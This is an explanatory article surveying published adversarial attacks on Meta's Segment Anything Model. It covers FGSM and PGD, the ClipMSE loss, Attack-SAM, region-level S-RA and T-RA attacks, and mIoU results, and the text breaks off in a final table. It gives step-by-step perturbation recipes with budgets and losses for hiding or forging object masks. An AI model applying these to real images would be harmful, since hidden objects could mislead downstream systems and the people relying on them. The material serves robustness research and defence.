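# Adversarial attacks on the Segment Anything Model, from known prompts to the image encoder

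## How SAM works and what an attacker may know

The Segment Anything Model (SAM) is an image-segmentation model that Meta AI released in April 2023. A user marks an object in an image with a prompt, usually a click or a box, and SAM returns a mask, the set of pixels that make up the object. SAM doesn't label the object, so a click on a dog returns the dog's mask without the label "dog". In *Segment Anything*, Mintun, Ravi and colleagues (2023) trained SAM on SA-1B, a dataset they built of 11 million images and 1.1 billion masks, and released the model under an open licence. They designed SAM to handle kinds of images absent from its training data and to work as part of larger systems, for example with an object detector that supplies the boxes. Meta has since released SAM 2 and SAM 3.

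An adversarial attack on SAM changes an image's pixels so slightly that a person would hardly notice, in order to spoil the mask or make it vanish. About a month after SAM appeared, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) presented what they believed to be the first study of such attacks in *Attack-SAM*. Their basic attack assumes that the attacker knows where the user will click. Later attacks dropped that assumption, and several ignore clicks and distort what SAM computes from the image before it receives any click. This is possible because separate networks process the image and the prompt, and SAM combines their outputs only at the end.

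### From a click to a mask

Suppose a user uploads a photograph of a person in a shirt and clicks on the shirt. SAM rescales the photograph to fit a square of 1024 × 1024 pixels and pads the shorter side. The square goes into the image encoder, a large vision transformer (ViT), a network that splits an image into patches and exchanges information between them. The encoder outputs the embedding, a grid of 64 × 64 cells with 256 numbers in each, according to the supplementary material of *Segment Anything* (2023). Each cell corresponds to a patch of 16 × 16 pixels, but its numbers also depend on the rest of the image, because most of the encoder's layers exchange information within windows of 14 × 14 cells and four layers exchange it across the whole image. Changing pixels in the sky can therefore change the numbers in the cells that cover the shirt.

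The encoder's three sizes, from smallest to largest, are ViT-B, ViT-L and ViT-H. Mintun and colleagues found ViT-H substantially better than ViT-B but only marginally better than ViT-L on a suite of 23 datasets, and they made ViT-H the default. Each size has its own weights, so a perturbation optimised against one may not work on another.

A much smaller network, the prompt encoder, turns the click into a vector of 256 numbers. It adds an encoding of the click's position to a learned vector that marks the point as foreground (inside the wanted object) or background (outside it). A box becomes two such vectors, one for its top-left corner and one for its bottom-right. The user can also supply a rough mask, which the network shrinks to the 64 × 64 grid and adds to the embedding cell by cell. Mintun and colleagues experimented with text prompts, but Hugging Face, whose software library includes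 SAM, noted in its documentation that the official code did not seem to support them.

The mask decoder combines embedding and prompt. It takes the click's vector together with a few learned vectors, the output tokens, each of which will define one mask. In two rounds of processing these vectors draw information from one another and from the embedding, and the embedding takes in information from them. The decoder then enlarges the embedding to 256 × 256 positions with 32 numbers at each, and it converts each output token into a vector of 32 numbers too. The score at position (i, j) is the dot product of the two:

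score(i, j) = u₁(i, j) · v₁ + u₂(i, j) · v₂ + … + u₃₂(i, j) · v₃₂

Here u(i, j) comes from the enlarged embedding and v from the output token. SAM resizes the scores to match the original image. Pixels with a score above zero, which corresponds to a probability above one half, belong to the mask, and the rest are background. Since even a score of −0.1 puts a pixel outside the mask, an attacker who wants to delete a mask needs to push its positive scores just below zero.

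The click on the shirt is ambiguous, since the user may want the shirt or the whole person. A model with one output would learn to average the possible answers. SAM instead predicts three masks for a single prompt, which often correspond to a whole, a part and a subpart. It also gives each mask a quality score, which estimates how well the mask overlaps the object, so applications can take the mask with the highest score. A second click mostly removes the ambiguity, and SAM then returns one mask from a fourth output token reserved for this case. Both the masks and the quality scores depend on the embedding, so a perturbation can change the result by altering the masks and, in principle, by changing which of the three ranks first.

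### One embedding for every prompt

Nearly all the computation happens in the image encoder. The mask decoder needs less than 1% of the encoder's compute, and once the embedding is ready, the prompt encoder and mask decoder together take about 50 milliseconds in a web browser. Mintun and colleagues chose this split so that people could work with SAM interactively. The encoder runs once when the image arrives, and every later click, box or correction reuses the stored embedding. A spoiled embedding therefore affects every prompt, because a new prompt only specifies more about what the user wants and adds no information about the image.

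SAM can also segment everything in an image without a user. The program places a 32 × 32 grid of points over the image and treats each point as a click. Each of the 1,024 points produces three masks, for a total of 3,072 candidates, many of which are duplicates or poor masks. When Mintun and colleagues generated SA-1B this way, they kept a candidate only if its quality score was at least 88 out of 100 and the masks produced at thresholds of −1 and +1 overlapped by at least 95%. They also removed near-duplicates and masks that covered 95% or more of the image. They ran the same procedure on 20 zoomed-in crops of each image and ended with about 100 masks per image.

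The grid is fixed, so an attacker who expects this mode knows every prompt in advance. A blank area in the output can mean either that SAM predicted no mask there or that the masks it predicted fell below the cut-offs for quality or stability.

### How an attacker computes the change

An ordinary digital image stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255. The perturbation budget, ε, limits how far the attacker may change each value. With ε = 8/255, a value of 120 may become anything from 112 to 128. The attacker may change all the values at once.

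Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, used a linear model to explain how many small changes can add up to a large effect. Suppose a model multiplies each of n inputs by a weight and adds up the products. If the attacker moves every input by ε in the direction of its weight's sign, the sum grows by ε · m · n, where m is the average size of a weight. A colour image of 1024 × 1024 pixels has about 3.1 million values, so even at ε = 1/255 the sum grows by more than 12,000m. Random noise has no such effect on average because its contributions cancel out. SAM's encoder is not linear, so the calculation gives only an intuition for it.

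For a real network, the attacker first chooses a loss L, a number that measures how far the output has moved from some reference. The gradient of L with respect to the pixels shows in which direction a small change in each value would raise the loss. The fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which Goodfellow and colleagues introduced, keeps only the sign of that gradient and moves every value by the full budget in one step:

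x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓL)

Projected gradient descent (PGD) repeats the operation with smaller steps. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the update as

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π(xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓL))

where α is the step size, t counts the steps and Π is the projection, which clips every value back to within ε of the original image. Attackers also clip to the valid range, so a value of 254 can rise by one level at most.

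With a budget of 3/255 and a step size of 2/255, a colour value of 120 rises to 122 at the first step if the gradient is positive. The attacker then runs the changed image through the network again and computes a new gradient. If the gradient is still positive, the second step raises the value to 124, which is one level over the budget, and the projection brings it back to 123. If the gradient is now negative, the value returns to 120. FGSM with the same budget would go straight to 123, with no later step to correct it. Zhang and colleagues used a budget of 8/255, a step size of 2/255 and ten steps, so a value can reach the edge of the budget in four steps and still have six in which to change direction.

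Both formulas raise the loss. To lower it, the attacker replaces the plus sign with a minus. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) describes targeted FGSM as a single step of gradient descent on the loss for the chosen label. With SAM, the sign depends on how the attacker defines the loss. For example, Zhang and colleagues erase masks by minimising the distance between SAM's scores and a negative value.

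PGD is not guaranteed to find the worst perturbation within the budget. Mądry and colleagues started it from 100,000 random points around each of several images and found that the final losses were close together. They conjectured that no other method that relies on gradients alone would do much better. Their evidence comes from small classifiers of handwritten digits and thumbnail photographs, and it may not hold for a model as large as SAM. An image that withstands ten steps of PGD may also still be vulnerable to a longer attack. In *Segment (Almost) Nothing*, Croce and Hein (2023) ran 100 steps of a PGD variant that adapts its own step size, and still described this as a small computational budget for an adversarial attack.

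PGD works with any loss that has a gradient, and the choice of loss divides the attacks on SAM. Croce and Hein set the two main options side by side. Write f(x, P) for the mask that SAM predicts from image x and prompt P, φ(x) for the embedding, and δ for the perturbation. A prompt-based attack maximises

L( f(x + δ, P), f(x, P) )

and an encoder attack maximises

‖φ(x + δ) − φ(x)‖²

The second expression does not contain P. Its only objective is the distance between the two embeddings, called the embedding divergence, and the attacker never runs the mask decoder. The attacker hopes that a badly distorted embedding will yield bad masks for any prompt. The formula does not guarantee this, because the decoder could be insensitive to some of the distortion, so researchers have to measure the effect of encoder attacks on actual masks.

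### Knowledge of the model and knowledge of the prompt

An attacker needs a network's weights to compute gradients through it. In the white-box setting, the attacker has them. This setting is more realistic for SAM than for many commercial models, since anyone can download the released weights. In the black-box setting, the attacker lacks the target model's weights, for instance because a company runs its own fine-tuned version of SAM behind a web service. The attacker then usually relies on transfer between models, optimising the perturbation against a surrogate model and applying it to the target. Goodfellow and colleagues cite earlier findings that one adversarial image often fools classifiers with different architectures and training data.

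The attacker may also not know the prompt, an input that ordinary image classifiers don't take. Some attacks assume the exact click or box is known. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* (2024) assumes the attacker knows which object the user will select but not where on it the click will fall, so the perturbation must hide the object from clicks anywhere on it. An attack on the image encoder assumes nothing about the prompt.

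How much an attacker can know about the prompts depends on how people use SAM. Zheng, Zhang and Hao (2023), in *Black-Box Targeted Adversarial Attack on Segment Anything (SAM)*, object that an attack tied to one prompt position has little practical use, because users of an interactive tool place prompts wherever they like. This criticism is fair for interactive tools but has less force where software supplies the prompts. The prompt grid for segment-everything mode is public, and if a detector feeds boxes to SAM, an attacker with the same detector can at least compute the boxes for the clean image.

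An attacker's knowledge of the model and knowledge of the prompt vary independently. Croce and Hein's encoder attack is prompt-agnostic but white-box, since it requires full access to the encoder's weights. The region-level attack requires knowledge of the object, but it has also been tested in a black-box setting, against real-world SAM services. Some papers don't separate the two kinds of knowledge. Zhang and colleagues list transfer from one click to another among their black-box experiments, although the attacker still uses SAM's own gradients, and Zheng and colleagues define a black-box attacker as one who has access to neither the model nor the prompt. It is clearer to use "white-box" and "black-box" only for the model and to state knowledge of the prompt separately.

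An attacker can also use prompts in the loss without knowing the user's prompt. In their experiments on transfer between prompts, Zhang and colleagues optimised one perturbation against as many as 400 clicks and then tested it on a different click.

| Attack | Access to the model | Knowledge of the prompt | Aim | Perturbation made for |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, basic attack | White-box | Exact click | Remove the mask | One image |
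| Zhang and colleagues, transfer between clicks | White-box | None; attacker guesses clicks | Remove the mask | One image |
| *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models* | Black-box in the tests on services | Object, not click | Hide the object | One image |
| Croce and Hein | White-box | None | Distort the embedding | One image, or all images |
| Zheng and colleagues | White-box, then black-box | None | Imitate a target image | One image |

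The last two columns show further differences. An untargeted attack succeeds with any sufficiently wrong result. A targeted attack must produce a particular result, such as the mask SAM would predict for another image, which is generally harder. Mask removal falls somewhere between, because the attacker wants a specific result, an empty mask. It fits better with the untargeted attacks because the attacker doesn't choose a new shape to replace the old one.

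Most attacks compute a new perturbation for each image. A universal perturbation is a single pattern, computed from a set of training images, that the attacker adds unchanged to images outside that set. The attacker runs the optimisation only once, but the pattern cannot adapt to the content of each new image.

### Three uses of mIoU

Almost all of these papers report mean intersection over union, or mIoU. The intersection over union of two masks is the number of pixels in both, divided by the number of pixels in at least one. It runs from 0 (no common pixel) to 1 (identical masks), and the papers average it over many images and prompts, sometimes giving it as a percentage. They differ in which two masks they compare, so a low value can mean that the attack succeeded in one paper and failed in another.

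Suppose a human annotator outlines an object of 1,000 pixels. On the clean image, SAM finds 800 of them and nothing else. After an attack, SAM finds only 200 of those 800. The attacker wanted a different mask, one covering 500 pixels in another part of the image.

Zhang and colleagues compare the attacked mask with SAM's own mask on the clean image. In the example, the score is 200/800, or 0.25, and a low score means the attack succeeded. Without an attack the score is 1 by definition, so the measure separates the attack's effect from SAM's ordinary mistakes. However, a mask that grows to fill the whole image scores about as low as one that shrinks to a few pixels, so the score cannot be used to tell what kind of change occurred.

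Croce and Hein compare SAM's mask with a human annotation, as Mintun and colleagues do when they measure SAM's accuracy. The example now gives 200/1,000, or 0.2, and a low score again means the attack succeeded. With this measure, however, the score is well below 1 even before an attack. Croce and Hein measured 59.86% for SAM on clean images, using one click per object and 589 masks from ADE20K, a dataset of annotated scenes. Part of the shortfall comes from ambiguity, because SAM may return a reasonable mask of the shirt where the annotator outlined the person. A score of 50% after an attack would be a drop of about 10 points by this measure, but a drop of 50 points if the comparison were with SAM's mask on the clean image.

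Zheng and colleagues compare the mask from the attacked image with the target mask, which SAM predicts for the target image under the same prompt, so a high score now means success. The attack in the example scores 0 and has failed, even though it destroyed three quarters of the original mask. A targeted attack can also start above zero, because two large masks near the centre of their images overlap by chance. Comparing the final score with the score on the unattacked image shows how much the attack raised it.

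## Erasing the mask at a known click (Attack-SAM)

An attack on an image classifier tries to change the image's label, for example from "dog" to anything else. A semantic-segmentation model labels every pixel, so an attacker can pursue the same goal pixel by pixel. SAM's masks carry no labels, so Zhang and colleagues attacked the mask itself. After their attack, a click on the dog should return an empty mask, or at least one much smaller than before. They call this goal mask removal. Later authors kept the distinction, and *Creating Blank Canvas Against AI-enabled Image Forgery* (2025) still describes attacks on SAM as fundamentally different from attacks on semantic segmentation.

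Zhang and colleagues used two standard attack methods, FGSM and PGD, and changed the loss to suit SAM's output. They were not trying to find the strongest possible attack.

### The ClipMSE loss

The attack removes the mask once no pixel scores above zero. Its loss should decrease as the scores fall and give the most weight to the highest scores, which have the furthest to go. It should also push the scores well below zero, because a pixel at −0.1 could easily return to the mask.

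The squared distance from a fixed negative value has these properties. Zhang and colleagues set the value to −10, since background pixels often score around that level. If yᵢ is the score of pixel i, their plain squared-error loss (MSE, for mean squared error) is, up to a constant factor,

L = Σ (yᵢ + 10)²

The attacker lowers this sum, which reaches zero only when every pixel scores exactly −10. That creates a problem for pixels below −10. A pixel at −15 is securely in the background, yet the loss treats it as five points off target and falls when its score rises. ClipMSE solves the problem by treating every score below −10 as if it were −10:

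L = Σ (max(yᵢ, −10) + 10)²

Four pixels with scores of 12, 3, −4 and −15 show the difference. The gradient is the rate at which the loss changes with the score y, which is 2(y + 10) for plain squared error.

| Score | In the mask? | MSE loss | MSE gradient | ClipMSE loss | ClipMSE gradient |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | Yes | 484 | 44 | 484 | 44 |
| 3 | Yes | 169 | 26 | 169 | 26 |
| −4 | No | 36 | 12 | 36 | 12 |
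| −15 | No | 25 | −10 | 0 | 0 |

Lowering the loss pushes a score down where the gradient is positive and up where it is negative. Both losses push hardest on the pixel with a score of 12. They also push the pixel at −4 further down to widen the margin, although it is already outside the mask. At −15, plain squared error pulls the score back up towards −10, while ClipMSE does not push it in either direction.

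This pull does harm mainly because the attacker can change the scores only through the image, where each colour value affects many scores at once. To decide whether to raise or lower a colour value, PGD multiplies each score's gradient by the colour value's effect on that score, adds up the products and takes the sign of the total.

Suppose that raising one colour value by one level raises the score of 3 by 0.1 and the score of −15 by 0.3, and doesn't affect the other two pixels. With plain squared error, the total is 26 × 0.1 − 10 × 0.3 = −0.4, so the attacker raises the colour value to reduce the loss. A PGD step of two levels then takes the pixel at 3 to about 3.2, deeper into the mask. With ClipMSE, the total is 26 × 0.1 = 2.6, so the attacker lowers the colour value and the score drops to about 2.8. In a photograph where the object fills a small part of the frame, thousands of background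 pixels may together affect plain squared error in the same way as the pixel at −15.

### Results at the attacked click

For each test, Zhang and colleagues picked a random click, recorded the mask SAM predicted there on the clean image, and attacked the image at the same click with a budget of 8/255.

With the ClipMSE loss, FGSM lowered the mIoU with the clean mask from 1 to 0.4807, and ten steps of PGD lowered it to 0.0487. With plain squared error, FGSM did almost as well, at 0.4868, but PGD lowered the mIoU only to 0.1639.

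The two losses give different results only under PGD. FGSM computes its single gradient on the clean image, where few background scores are far below −10, so both losses give nearly the same direction. Under PGD, more scores fall below −10 as the attack succeeds, and with plain squared error, more of each later step goes to raising them back toward −10. Zhang and colleagues similarly explain that a single step rarely pushes scores below the threshold, so clipping matters mainly for attacks with many steps.

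An average of 0.0487 could mean that about 5% of each mask survived, or that 95 masks in 100 vanished and five stayed intact. The example images suggest the first, since a tiny patch of mask remains after PGD. Zhang and colleagues do not give the number of test pairs or any measure of spread in their main text, so small differences such as 0.4807 against 0.4868 are weak evidence. The difference between FGSM and ten-step PGD is far larger. *Robustness of SAM* (2023), which shares several authors with *Attack-SAM*, also concluded that SAM was moderately resilient to FGSM but not to PGD, even at very small budgets.

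### What happens at another click

To test what happens when a user clicks somewhere else, Zhang and colleagues optimised a perturbation at one click, the source, and then prompted SAM at a different click, the target. The mIoU between the target click's masks before and after the attack was 0.4234. The perturbation removed more than half of the overlap at the target click, but it worked much less well there than at the source click. If the test pairs are comparable, ten PGD steps did slightly more damage at the target click than one FGSM step did at the source click.

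Zhang and colleagues suggested that the perturbation concentrates on the area around the source click, because SAM predicts a mask around the point it receives. The attack would then have less effect on objects elsewhere in the image. To test the idea, they attacked many source clicks together. A joint loss can simply add up the ClipMSE losses for all the clicks:

L = L(click 1) + L(click 2) + … + L(click K)

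With K = 100 guessed clicks, the mIoU at the target click fell to 0.1247, and with K = 400 it fell to 0.0971. An attacker who guesses enough clicks can therefore do nearly as much damage as one who knows the target click. Extra guesses soon add little, though. Raising K from 1 to 100 lowered the mIoU by about 0.30, while raising it from 100 to 400 lowered it by less than 0.03, and the final value was still twice the 0.0487 at a known click.

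The joint attack works partly because the goal at every click is to lower the scores, so a change that helps at one click often helps at others. A targeted attack, by contrast, may need different scores at the same pixel for different clicks.

The experiment does not show how well the attack transfers to objects that contain no source click. If an attacker spread 400 clicks evenly over a square of 1024 × 1024 pixels, every patch of about 51 × 51 pixels would contain one. Most user clicks would then land close to a source click, often on the same object, so the result would owe more to thorough coverage than to transfer to new objects. Separate results for objects with and without source clicks would settle the question, but Zhang and colleagues do not report them. The distinction matters little to an attacker whose clicks cover the objects a user might choose.

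The computation needed for the attack grows more slowly than the number of guessed clicks. The image encoder runs once per PGD step however many clicks the attacker uses, and only the two small networks run for each click. Each decoder run takes less than 1% of the encoder's compute, so 400 clicks add the equivalent of less than four encoder runs to each step. If the gradient computation grows in proportion, a step against 400 clicks takes less than five times as much compute as a step against one. Using more clicks also requires more memory, and the attacker must repeat the optimisation for every new image.

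All these tests used clicks as both source and target. An attack that still works when the click moves can fail when the type of prompt changes. In examples from *Robust SAM* (2025), an attack optimised on points failed when the user drew a box, and one optimised on boxes failed when the user clicked. *Universal Cross-Prompt Adversarial Attacks on Promptable Concept Segmentation* (2026) listed Attack-SAM among the methods that lose much of their effect when prompts vary. The rise from 0.0487 to 0.4234 supports that judgement for the one-click attack, but with 100 or 400 clicks Attack-SAM can recover most of the lost effect when the new prompt is also a click.

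### Transfer from an ImageNet classifier

In every experiment so far, the attacker computed gradients through SAM itself. Zhang and colleagues also tried an attack without SAM's weights. They optimised a perturbation against a surrogate model, a vision transformer trained to classify photographs from ImageNet, a large labelled image collection. They then gave the perturbed image to SAM and prompted it at many points. Several masks disappeared, but many remained.

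Zhang and colleagues call this a partial success and consider it unsurprising, given how much the tasks differ. The perturbation was optimised to disturb a label, without reference to masks. The two models share a broad type of architecture, which may explain why the perturbation transferred at all.

The evidence is an example image without an mIoU, so it cannot show how often such an attack works. There is also no comparison with random noise of the same strength, which would show how many masks disappear without optimisation. Transfer is more plausible between closely related models, and *Transferable Adversarial Attacks on SAM and Its Downstream Models* later used SAM as the surrogate for attacking models that others had fine-tuned from it.

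### Enlarged, moved and borrowed masks

The same approach can add to a mask. To enlarge one, Zhang and colleagues replaced −10 with a positive threshold T and reversed the clipping:

L = Σ (min(yᵢ, T) − T)²

Background pixels now have the largest losses, and the attacker raises their scores until they join the mask. Pixels already above T contribute nothing to the loss, just as pixels below −10 contribute nothing to ClipMSE. In the example, one random click produced a mask covering the entire image.

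Enlarging a mask does not control its final shape. Zhang and colleagues next tried to control the shape, starting with the mask that SAM predicted on the clean image. They made SAM return a copy of that mask in a new position, either alongside the original or in its place. They also flipped the mask horizontally and vertically. Moving a mask was harder than copying it because the perturbation has to remove the old mask as well as create the new one.

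Zhang and colleagues then chose target shapes unrelated to the object under the click. With a click on a dog, SAM returned a circle or a square at a random position. In another test, they used the mask that SAM predicts at a different click in the same picture as the target. A click on the dog then returned a mask that included a person's legs but still contained part of the dog. Finally, they used a mask from another photograph. SAM returned the outline of a cow for a click on a dog and, in a second pair of images, the outline of a dog for a click on a cow.

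These results matter because a wrong mask can do more harm than a missing one. A program can easily detect an empty mask and ask the user to try again, but a clean outline in the wrong place may go unnoticed. There is much less evidence for the targeted variants than for mask removal. Zhang and colleagues give no success rate, only example images showing that a perturbation within the budget can produce such masks. They acknowledge that small stray patches sometimes appeared outside the target and that they had tried a limited range of shapes.

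### Raising SAM's training loss

An attacker can also leave the type of error open and simply make SAM's answer as bad as possible. Huang, Cao and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Segment Anything*, did this by using the loss on which Meta had trained SAM. During training, the optimiser adjusts the weights to lower this loss. In the attack, the weights stay fixed and the attacker adjusts the pixels to raise it. (Huang and colleagues print the objective as a minimisation, but their stated aim, a mask noticeably different from the annotation, requires a maximum.)

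SAM's training loss combines focal loss and Dice loss, weighted 20 to 1. Focal loss is computed for each pixel separately and gives little weight to pixels that the model already classifies confidently and correctly. Dice loss measures how poorly the predicted and annotated masks overlap. Both require the attacker to have an annotated mask, while ClipMSE requires only SAM's own scores.

Huang and colleagues attacked the ViT-H version of SAM on 11,186 images from SA-1B and 200 street scenes from KITTI, a driving dataset. For each image, they picked one annotated object at random and clicked on a random point inside it. They ran FGSM and three methods that each took ten steps of 1/255: PGD, the closely related basic iterative method (BIM), and SegPGD, a variant of PGD for segmentation models.

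On SA-1B, PGD at 8/255 lowered the mIoU with the annotation from 0.955 to 0.607. Huang and colleagues average the overlap for the object with the overlap for the background, which stayed at 0.980 because the background is usually so large. This makes the attack look much weaker than Zhang and colleagues'. The object's own overlap with the annotation fell from 0.911 to 0.235 under PGD and to 0.651 under FGSM. SegPGD, although designed for segmentation, was weaker than ordinary PGD by this measure, lowering the overlap to 0.347.

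Even 0.235 isn't directly comparable with the 0.0487 in *Attack-SAM*. When SAM returned several masks for a click, Huang and colleagues kept the one that best matched the annotation, so the attack had to spoil all of them to lower the score. They also used a smaller step size and compared SAM's mask with an annotation rather than with SAM's mask on the clean image.

The attack mostly removed parts of the object, although the training loss does not require an empty mask. The share of the object's pixels that SAM included fell from 95.3% to 37.0%, while SAM still classified 99.4% of background pixels correctly. On individual images, the mask could grow instead. When Huang and colleagues clicked on a train window, PGD and BIM made the mask spill over the window's edges, while SegPGD made it shrink.

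PGD also lowered the object's overlap on SA-1B at smaller budgets, to 0.419 at 2/255 and 0.709 at 0.5/255. The 0.5/255 result has limited practical meaning because an ordinary image file cannot store a change of half a colour level.

Huang and colleagues also repeated the KITTI attacks with a squared-error loss from earlier work, which compares the two kinds of loss more fairly than results from two separate papers would. The table gives the object's overlap with its annotation after PGD, where lower values mean a stronger attack. The overlap on clean images was 0.597.

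| Budget | PGD on training loss | PGD on squared error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5/255 | 0.489 | 0.505 |
| 1/255 | 0.431 | 0.489 |
| 2/255 | 0.291 | 0.317 |
| 4/255 | 0.207 | 0.186 |
| 8/255 | 0.191 | 0.106 |

At 8/255, squared error was stronger with all four attack methods. It is less certain that the training loss is stronger at small budgets, because squared error did better with SegPGD at 1/255 and 2/255, and the KITTI set has only 200 images.

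The losses weight high-confidence pixels differently, which may explain the result at 8/255. The training loss depends on probabilities, and a score of 12 corresponds to a probability of 0.999994. Lowering that score to 11 changes the probability by only about 0.00001, so the attacker gains almost nothing, whereas lowering a score from 3 to 2 changes the probability by about 0.07. An attack on the training loss therefore concentrates on lower-confidence pixels and may neglect the high-confidence centre of an object. Squared error, in the form Zhang and colleagues used, gives more weight to high-confidence pixels. Lowering a score from 12 to 11 reduces the loss by 43, compared with 25 for lowering a score from 3 to 2. Huang and colleagues did not test this explanation, and it would apply to their experiment only if they used the same form of squared error.

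## Hiding an object from any click in a region

An attacker often knows which object to hide but not where the user will click. To hide a traffic sign in a photograph, for example, the attack has to work for clicks on the sign's centre, rim or lettering. *Practical Region-level Attack against Segment Anything Models*, a CVPR 2024 workshop paper by Yifan Shen, Zhengyuan Li and Gang Wang, describes an attack for this situation. The attacker draws a rectangle around the object and tries to make SAM fail for a click anywhere inside it.

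### From one click to a grid

Shen and colleagues start from ClipMSE, the loss that lowers SAM's scores at a known click. Write L(x + δ, p) for the value of that loss when the user clicks at point p on the perturbed image. Since the attacker doesn't know p, the attack minimises the expected loss, which is the average over every click the user might make in the rectangle R:

δ* = argmin E[ L(x + δ, p) ], with p uniform over R and every |δᵢ| ≤ ε

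A rectangle of 400 × 400 pixels contains 160,000 possible clicks, and each would need its own run of the mask decoder. The Sampling-based Region Attack (S-RA) replaces them with an even grid P of m × n points:

L(S-RA) = (1 / mn) · Σ L(x + δ, p), summed over the points p in P

With a spacing of 50 pixels, the grid has 8 × 8 points. The user will rarely click exactly on a grid point, but if the points sit at the centres of their cells, every click falls within about 35 pixels of one. The attack relies on nearby clicks producing similar masks.

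S-RA closely resembles the joint attack in which Zhang and colleagues added up the losses for 100 or 400 guessed clicks. Dividing the sum by mn doesn't affect the attack, because PGD uses only the sign of the gradient. The choice of clicks is new, since they all lie on or around one object. Shen and colleagues expect an even grid to cover the rectangle better than random clicks would, but they don't compare the two.

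A low average also doesn't guarantee that the object stays hidden from every click. The average would still be low if the mask vanished at 60 of the 64 grid points but remained at the other four. An attacker who needs every click to fail would minimise the largest of the 64 losses instead. ClipMSE partly achieves this because squaring gives the most weight to the masks with the highest remaining scores.

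### What knowing the exact click is worth

Shen and colleagues tested S-RA on 200 random images from SA-1B, with full access to ViT-B, the smallest of SAM's encoders. Each rectangle was a third as wide and a third as high as the image. They clicked on a random point in it and compared SAM's masks before and after the attack. That point could lie on an object, on the background or on something that extended beyond the rectangle, so the test measures how well the attack removes whatever mask SAM predicts there. This is slightly different from hiding one chosen object.

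For comparison, they ran the one-click version of Attack-SAM on the centre of the rectangle and tested it with the same kind of random click. The table gives the mIoU between SAM's masks on the attacked and clean images, so lower values mean a stronger attack.

| Budget | Attack-SAM at the centre | S-RA |
|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 20.56% | 2.99% |
| 4/255 | 10.48% | 1.75% |
| 8/255 | 4.28% | 1.52% |
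| 16/255 | 3.69% | 1.27% |

S-RA performs best at every budget, but the baseline is surprisingly strong. At 8/255, an attack on a single guessed click removes about 96% of the overlap at another click in the rectangle. Shen and colleagues, like Zheng and colleagues, object that Attack-SAM depends on a known prompt. That is true of how it computes its loss, but at ordinary budgets the attacker doesn't need the exact click, and a guess near the middle of the target is enough.

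The grid matters more when the perturbation budget is small. At 2/255 it cuts the remaining overlap to about a seventh of the baseline's, while at 16/255 the two attacks differ by less than 2.5 points. So S-RA is most useful to an attacker who wants the faintest possible perturbation.

These results seem to conflict with those of Zhang and colleagues, whose one-click attack left an mIoU of 42.34% when they tested it at a different click. The distance between clicks explains part of the difference. On a square image, a random click in the rectangle is on average 0.13 image widths from the centre, whereas two random clicks anywhere in the image are on average about 0.52 widths apart. Clicks that are closer together are more likely to fall on the same object and so produce the same mask.

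Distance can't be the whole explanation, though. The 4.28% for an unknown click is lower than the 4.87% that Zhang and colleagues reported for a known one at the same budget. Some other part of the setup must have made the attack stronger, perhaps the small encoder, the images or the number of PGD steps. A direct test would compare S-RA with Attack-SAM using 100 guessed clicks on the same images, but Shen and colleagues compare S-RA only with the one-click version.

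### Averaging over altered copies of the image

S-RA needs gradients from the model under attack. When the attacker has only a surrogate model, the perturbation tends to exploit peculiarities that other models don't share. The Transferable Region Attack (T-RA) counters this by computing each step on several altered copies of the image, so only changes that work on most copies accumulate.

T-RA makes the copies with spectrum transformation, a technique from earlier work on image classifiers. The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a sum of wave patterns. Slow waves describe smooth areas and fast ones describe edges and textures. Shen and colleagues reason that different versions of SAM rely on different frequencies, so changing the strength of the waves should imitate a change of model. The transformation is

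ST(x) = iDCT( DCT(x + η) ⊙ U )

Here η is random noise, and U holds one random multiplier between 1 − ρ and 1 + ρ for each wave. The operation ⊙ multiplies each wave by its multiplier, and iDCT turns the result back into an image. With ρ = 0.1, each wave becomes up to 10% weaker or stronger.

The attack then proceeds as follows:

1. Start with a perturbation δ of zero.
2. Transform the clean image with fresh random values and add δ to the result.
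3. Run this copy through the surrogate, compute the S-RA loss over the grid of clicks and take its gradient with respect to the pixels.
4. Keep only the sign of the gradient and multiply it by the step size α.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until there are M such signed steps, average them and add the average to δ.
6. Add δ to the original image and clip every value back to within ε of the original.
7. Return to step 2 until the attack has made N updates.

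Suppose α is two colour levels and there are four copies. If three gradients call for a lower colour value and one for a higher one, the average step is (−2 − 2 − 2 + 2)/4 = −1. If the copies split evenly, the value doesn't move at all. PGD on a single image would have moved it by two levels either way. (The published listing adds the signed gradient, which would raise the loss. Since the attack has to lower it, a working version must subtract.)

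The next table gives the results when the attacker optimises on ViT-B and the user runs ViT-H, the largest encoder. T-RA uses ρ = 0.1.

| Budget | Attack-SAM at the centre | S-RA | T-RA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2/255 | 59.58% | 46.32% | 45.01% |
| 4/255 | 48.49% | 43.32% | 17.70% |
| 8/255 | 43.95% | 40.75% | 9.34% |
| 16/255 | 32.47% | 31.64% | 11.43% |

The grid alone barely improves transfer between models. At 8/255, S-RA beats the one-click attack by only three points, and both leave more than 40% of the overlap, while T-RA leaves less than 10%. T-RA has almost no advantage over S-RA at 2/255, and it becomes slightly weaker when the budget doubles from 8/255 to 16/255. The same perturbations transfer better to the middle-sized ViT-L, where T-RA leaves 13.37% of the overlap at 4/255 and 4.40% at 8/255.

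It is less clear whether the altered frequencies cause the improvement. Shen and colleagues varied ρ at 4/255 and found the lowest mIoU at ρ = 0.1, but ρ = 0.01 did nearly as well, with 19.32%. At ρ = 0.01, no wave changes by more than 1%, yet the mIoU is less than half of S-RA's 43.32%. Most of the improvement therefore probably comes from the added noise or from averaging over many copies. The averaging also requires M gradients per update instead of one, and no experiment gives S-RA the same computation.

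Grid density has a smaller effect. Widening the spacing from 50 to 80 pixels raised T-RA's mIoU from 8.97% to 12.69%. In a 400 × 400 pixel rectangle, that change would reduce the number of clicks from 64 to 25.

### Other models and a public service

Shen and colleagues also tested the ViT-B perturbations on models that other groups had derived from SAM or built to do the same job. EfficientSAM, FastSAM and MobileSAM are designed for speed, and HQ-SAM for more precise masks. The table lists the models in order of increasing mIoU at 8/255, with values rounded to whole percentages. The letters mark different sizes of the same model.

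| Model under attack | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 | 16/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HQ-SAM (B) | 52% | 21% | 3% | 0% |
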